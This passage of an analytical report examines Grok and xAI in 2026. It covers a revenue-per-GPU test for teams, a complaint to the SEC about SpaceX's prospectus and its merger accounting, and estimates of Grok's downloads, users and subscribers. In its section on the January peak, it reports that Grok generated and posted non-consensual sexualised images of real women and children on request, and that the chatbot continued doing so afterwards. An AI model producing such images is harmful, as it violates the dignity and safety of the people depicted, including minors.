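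Together these amount to a standard of revenue per GPU, under which a team must earn at least as much from its chips as a tenant would pay to rent them. If Anthropic's first monthly payment covered the roughly 325,000 chips in its agreement, it paid about $3,800 per chip that month. At that rate, a Grok team with 10,000 chips would have to bring in about $38 million a month to match the rent.

This is a sensible test for a finished product. When SpaceX uses a chip itself, it gives up the rent it could have charged, and a product that never earns back that rent makes the company poorer. The threat may also encourage engineers to fix the poor training performance that Michael Nicolls complained about in April. The November layoffs at Grok Imagine fit the same reasoning.

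It is a poor test for research. Suppose an experiment needs 10,000 chips for a month and has a 10% chance of finding an improvement worth $500 million. The experiment is worth $50 million on average, so the company should run it even though it costs $38 million in lost rent. But nine times out of ten, the engineer will have given up $38 million in rent and found no improvement. An engineer who could lose the job over wasted chips has good reason to choose a safer, less useful experiment. Small trials before a large training run have a similar problem, because the mistakes they prevent never appear as revenue.

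Musk may have meant the group chat's name to provoke the engineers into working harder. The name came six months after The Information's count, so it cannot explain those departures, but it may affect whether the remaining researchers want to stay. Someone who joined to build a leading model might accept a demanding boss, but would probably be bothered to hear that the chips were worth more to Anthropic.

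### The complaint about the prospectus

On 16 June, four days after SpaceX listed its shares, SOC Investment Group, which advises pension funds with ties to trade unions, complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) about SpaceX's disclosures to investors. SOC pointed out that SpaceX's amended filing of 3 June did not disclose that most of xAI's co-founders had left between February and late March, or that Musk had said in March that xAI was being rebuilt. According to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026), SOC also objected that SpaceX had not discussed testing xAI's assets for impairment, a significant and unexpected fall in the value a company can recover from an asset.

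The accounting part of this complaint is weaker than the $250 billion price of xAI makes it seem. When a company buys an unrelated business, it records the assets at their current value and records as goodwill whatever it paid beyond the value of everything it can identify separately. If SpaceX had bought xAI from an unrelated owner, goodwill would probably have made up most of the $250 billion, and the loss of the founders would have been a serious reason to ask whether the goodwill was still worth that much.

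However, Musk controlled both companies, so SpaceX treated the purchase as a merger under common control. In such a merger, the buyer records the other company's assets at their existing book values and adds no new goodwill. The $250 billion did not become an asset in SpaceX's accounts, so SpaceX could not write it down, no matter how many founders left.

SpaceX still had to consider whether to write down the assets already on xAI's books, largely chips and data centres. Under US accounting rules, a company tests such assets when events suggest that it may not recover their recorded value. It adds up the cash it expects them to bring in, after running costs, and writes them down only if the total is below the recorded value. Chips recorded at $10 billion and expected to bring in $15 billion would not be written down, even if everyone who had planned to train Grok on them had left. By June,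 SpaceX had a tenant paying $1.25 billion a month, which made it easier to argue that the data centres would earn back their cost.

The segment had also inherited assets from Twitter, including its brand. In 2023, the segment's accounts included a $3.8 billion impairment of that brand, which became useless when Musk renamed the network X. Losing researchers does not reduce the value of chips in the same way, and accounting rules do not normally let a company record its staff as an asset.

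SOC's argument about disclosure was stronger. SpaceX warned investors in general terms about "changes in personnel" and reorganisations in its AI business, but it also listed "World-Class Talent" among its strengths. A reader of that claim would reasonably want to know that all of xAI's founders except Musk had left. Professional investors could have learned this from the news, but a prospectus should let people judge a company without months of following the press.

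SOC owned no SpaceX shares and had already cautioned investors against buying them. It was therefore not neutral, but that does not affect whether the filing was complete. The SEC declined to comment on a specific company, and SpaceX did not immediately respond to Bloomberg. SOC said it would wait for the SEC to publish its staff's comments on the filing to see whether the staff had asked SpaceX about impairment.

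## Grok's downloads, active users and subscribers

Monthly downloads of Grok's app fell by nearly 60% while its builders were leaving, from more than 20 million in January 2026 to about 8.3 million in April. The Wall Street Journal published these estimates from AppMagic, an app-tracking firm, and Social Media Today summarised the Journal's report.

Downloads mostly measure how many new people try an app. Someone who installed Grok in 2025 and opens it every day adds nothing to the 2026 download total. The number of users can therefore keep rising while downloads fall, if more people start using the app than stop.

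### How outside firms estimate downloads

Apple and Google do not publish exact download totals. Google's store shows only a broad range, which SeoProfy, a search marketing company, reported as "50M+" for Grok.

Tracking firms therefore rely on indirect evidence. They typically record an app's position in the store charts and use sales data from some developers to estimate how many downloads each position represents. Many also follow a panel of people who let software record which apps they install and open, then scale the results up to the whole population. Muppidi reports in *ChatGPT Nears 900 Million Weekly Active Users But Gemini is Catching Up* that one such firm, Sensor Tower, says it tracks 5 million consumers worldwide.

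Similarweb, another tracking firm, put Grok's January downloads at only about 16 million, up from roughly 11 million in December, according to Mordi, who writes for the site Aigazine. Neither firm's total is necessarily wrong, since the firms may cover different countries or treat reinstallations differently. Small differences in method also have large effects near the top of the charts. Suppose two firms agree on the tenth-placed app's downloads, but one assumes that downloads are proportional to 1/rank^0.8 and the other to 1/rank^0.9. The second firm's estimate for the top app will be 10^0.1, or about 1.26, times the first's, which would turn 16 million into 20 million.

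The cause of the gap is unclear. But comparing one firm's January and April figures cancels out any error that stays the same from month to month, so the fall of nearly 60% is more reliable than either total.

### Who uses Grok, and who pays

Usage fell much less than downloads did. According to Aaj TV's *Elon Musk’s Grok loses users in 2026 as rivals surge ahead* (2026), Similarweb estimated that the app averaged 13.9 million daily users worldwide in March and 12.2 million in April. Daily visits to Grok's website fell from 10.5 million to 9.3 million. The app still had 83.5% more daily users than in April 2025, but it had dropped from second among chatbot apps in January to fifth.

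Grok's share of daily chatbot app users in the United States rose from 1.6% in January 2025 to 15.2% in January 2026, according to Apptopia data in *Grok Is Gaining on ChatGPT and Gemini* (Kantrowitz, 2026). Reuters' *Musk's AI chatbot Grok gains US market share amid sexualized images backlash* (2026) gave 17.8% for the same month, also from Apptopia. Reuters' shares for ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok add up to 100%, so they evidently exclude all other apps. Apptopia's wider comparison gave ChatGPT 45.3% and Gemini 25.2%, so Grok's 15.2% is about 17.7% of the three apps' total, close to Reuters' figure.

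These app figures exclude people who use Grok inside X. SpaceX includes them in its own count, and told investors that about 117 million people a month were using Grok's AI features at the end of March. EconoTimes' *SpaceX Filing Put Grok AI Features at 117 Million Users in March* (2026) noted that this was 31% more than the 89 million SpaceX reported for the end of 2025. The count rose during a quarter in which app downloads were already falling. But it is a poor measure of how much people used Grok, because a person who asked it to explain one post on X may count the same as someone who used it all day.

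App data can miss much of a chatbot's use. Similarweb estimated that Gemini's app had 14.8 million daily users in April, although Google had reported more than 750 million monthly users in February (Nolan, 2026, *ChatGPT's market share is slipping as Google and rivals close the gap*). Part of the gap comes from comparing daily with monthly use, but many people also use Gemini on the web or through other Google products. Nolan also noted that app and web figures exclude businesses that connect their own software to a model.

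Grok had about 1.9 million subscribers to its SuperGrok plans in March, or 1.6% of its monthly users, compared with roughly 5% for ChatGPT in 2025, according to Fortune (2026). Another 4.4 million people paid for X Premium, which includes some access to Grok (Social Media Today). Counting them as Grok customers would raise the share to 5.4%, but many probably subscribe for other features of X.

The research firm Recon Analytics surveyed 260,000 Americans and found that 0.174% paid for Grok in the second quarter of 2026, while more than 6% paid for ChatGPT (Republic World's *Musk’s Grok Chatbot Falls Behind as ChatGPT, Claude, and Gemini Surge Ahead*). The Grok figure is far below 1.6% because it is a share of everyone surveyed, including people who have never opened Grok. It represents about 450 respondents, so its random error is around 9% of the figure in either direction.

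The survey result is reasonably consistent with SpaceX's count. The United States has roughly 265 million adults, and 0.174% of them is about 460,000 people, or a quarter of the 1.9 million subscribers. Americans also account for about a quarter of Grok's desktop web traffic, according to SeoProfy.

| Measure | Result | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| AppMagic, app downloads | More than 20 million in January, 8.3 million in April | Existing users, the website, Grok inside X |
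| Similarweb, daily app users | 13.9 million in March, 12.2 million in April | The website, Grok inside X |
| Apptopia, share of US daily app users | 15.2% in January | Other countries, the website, Grok inside X |
| SpaceX, monthly users | 117 million in March | How often each person used Grok |
| Recon Analytics, paying for Grok | 0.174% of Americans surveyed | Other countries, and probably many X Premium subscribers |

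Business adoption was also low. Fortune cited a 3% figure from Ramp, a company that tracks business spending on AI, and Republic World cited an Enterprise Technology Research study in which 7% of companies were actively using Grok.

### The January peak

The record downloads coincided with a scandal over sexualised images. In late December 2025, X users began asking Grok's account to alter photos of real women and children by removing their clothes or putting them in sexual positions, and Grok posted the results publicly. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, reported estimates of at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women. OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) gives a total of around 3 million between 29 December and 9 January, or about 250,000 a day. Of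 that total, 23,000 likely showed minors.

The app became more popular as the outrage grew. Kantrowitz, using Apptopia's data, reported that daily downloads rose from around 500,000 in late December to close to 1 million in early January. Molla's *Grok has been climbing Apple and Google's app store rankings* described the app's rise while critics were calling for both stores to remove it.

Several countries blocked or restricted Grok, and regulators opened investigations. X stopped Grok's account from making such images and limited some functions to paying users, but Reuters found in early February that the separate Grok chatbot still produced them on request. In May, SpaceX disclosed that it had set aside roughly $530 million for probable litigation losses, partly over these complaints, and several international investigations were still active (Particle's *SpaceX Tells Investors Grok’s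 Loose Guardrails Create Legal Risk*).

The scandal cannot account for all of January's downloads, since the app had been growing for months. Similarweb counted about 10 million downloads in November and 11 million in December. If downloads had grown by the same 11.7% in January, they would have reached about 12.3 million. The actual number was 3.7 million higher, so the scandal and anything else unusual that month accounted for less than a quarter of January's downloads. Nate Elliott, an analyst at Emarketer, told Reuters that promotion on X was probably the biggest reason for Grok's growth.

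The end of the scandal only partly explains the later fall in downloads. Something else was also keeping new users away, because April downloads were lower than those in November, before the scandal began. AppMagic's January figure was about 1.25 times Similarweb's. If the same ratio held in November, AppMagic would have counted about 12.5 million downloads that month. Its April figure was 8.3 million, a third lower. The conversion is rough, but AppMagic's April figure is also below Similarweb's unconverted November figure.

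### Did the staff exits cause the fall?

The timing suggests that the departures didn't start Grok's decline. Downloads peaked in January, before the merger, and were already lower in February, when the first of the remaining co-founders left. The number of US daily users was still growing in February and began to fall in March. Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) reported that Grok's share of US daily chatbot users fell from 15.3% to 13.5% in March while the whole market grew by 5%. These figures imply that about 7% fewer people used Grok each day.

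A researcher's departure also takes time to affect the product. V9, the base model in training that spring, did not reach the public until July, so a departure from the pretraining team in March could hardly have worsened the Grok that people used in April.

Losing product engineers can have a much faster effect, because an app may become slow or unreliable within days if nobody fixes its faults. The cuts at Grok Imagine could have driven away some Grok users by April, but there are no public figures on faults or response times to show whether they did.

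Another possible cause is that many of the people who arrived in January were only curious. New visitors outnumbered returning ones on Grok's website that month for the first time since March 2025 (Aigazine). In the United States, about half of casual users stop using AI apps each month, according to Apptopia. The Grok app grew from 47 million monthly users in December to 60 million in January, according to Similarweb. If all 13 million extra users were casual and half of those remaining left each month, only about 1.6 million would have remained in April, which alone would have reduced the January total by 19%. Apptopia's later data fit this explanation, since the proportion of frequent users grew as the total fell, meaning that casual users were leaving.

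The restrictions probably also discouraged some newcomers, because people who cannot try a feature for free have less reason to install the app. National bans seem to have mattered less by April, when daily app users fell by 15.6% in the United States, which had not blocked Grok, and by 12.5% worldwide.

Meanwhile, the number of people in the United States using Claude's app each day rose by 167% in March alone, and the app's share of the market reached 13.1% in April, up from 1.5% in January. It is less clear whether these users came from Grok. Apptopia found that Grok users who downloaded ChatGPT or Claude spent more time in Grok over the next 30 days. But it averaged time only over people who opened Grok on a given day, so the average excluded anyone who had abandoned it completely.

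The exits therefore did not start the decline, and fading curiosity, restrictions and stronger rivals could explain the drop up to April on their own. The data cannot show how much each of these contributed, or rule out a small contribution from the loss of product staff. Daily figures by country would help because the restrictions began on particular dates and differed between countries, while a weaker product would have affected Grok everywhere.

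The exits could have had a larger effect after April, when the decline continued. Grok had 28.2% fewer daily users in the US in June than in April. Its share in June was 8.7%, but Apptopia had added Meta AI to the comparison, which lowered every other app's share. Without Meta AI's 15%, Grok's share would have been about 10.2%, still a third lower than in February.

### Grok 4.6, Grok Bot and the end of the year

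Usage recovered slightly in August, when the company released Grok 4.6. Apptopia reported that US downloads rose 16.6% to 1.9 million, the first monthly increase since January. Daily users rose 1.9%, while the total for the leading apps fell 3.9%.

An increase of 1.9% is small enough to be partly due to chance. If a tracking firm followed one phone in a thousand, its panel would include about 1,000 of a million daily users, and random variation alone could move that count by 6% either way. Following the same phones every month reduces this variation but does not eliminate it.

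Time spent per user fell 13.5% in Grok in August but rose 6.8% across the other apps. Newcomers often use an app only briefly, which may explain part of the drop, but Grok's heaviest users also spent less time in it for the third month in a row.

Grok 4.6 scored close to the best models in independent tests, so this weak response suggests that most people do not choose a chatbot based on small differences in quality. Apptopia found that 86% of US users regularly used only one chatbot app in the second quarter. A major launch can still attract attention. Grok's daily iPhone downloads rose from 52,000 to 197,000 around the release of Grok 4 in July 2025, according to SeoProfy.

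Grok Bot, an agent that carries out tasks across apps and websites, grew much faster. It had fewer than 100,000 daily users in early September and more than 600,000 on 26 October, according to IT之家's *连续16天增长创纪录* (2026). The company launched the agent as a beta on 11 August, a day before Grok 4.6, so publicity for it may have contributed to the app's August gains. Grok Bot has no free version, though some users are on trials, and new users have paid between $30 and $200 a month since 12 October.

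SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said that Grok Bot had reached 800,000 paid weekly users in early October, double the September number (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Grok Bot is growing fast*). Some of these users may also be among the 1.9 million SuperGrok subscribers from March, so the two figures cannot simply be added. Musk wrote on 1 November that the cost of serving Grok Bot had been "unsustainably high" relative to its revenue.

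On 7 December, International Business Times' *ChatGPT vs Gemini vs Grok vs Claude* (2026) described Grok's growth over the year as largely stalled. ChatGPT had reached about 1.2 billion weekly users, and Claude's share of worldwide visits to chatbot websites had risen from under 2% to 11.7% in a year. The August app figures and the October figures for Grok Bot predate the November layoffs at Grok Imagine, so it is unclear whether the layoffs changed how many people use Grok.
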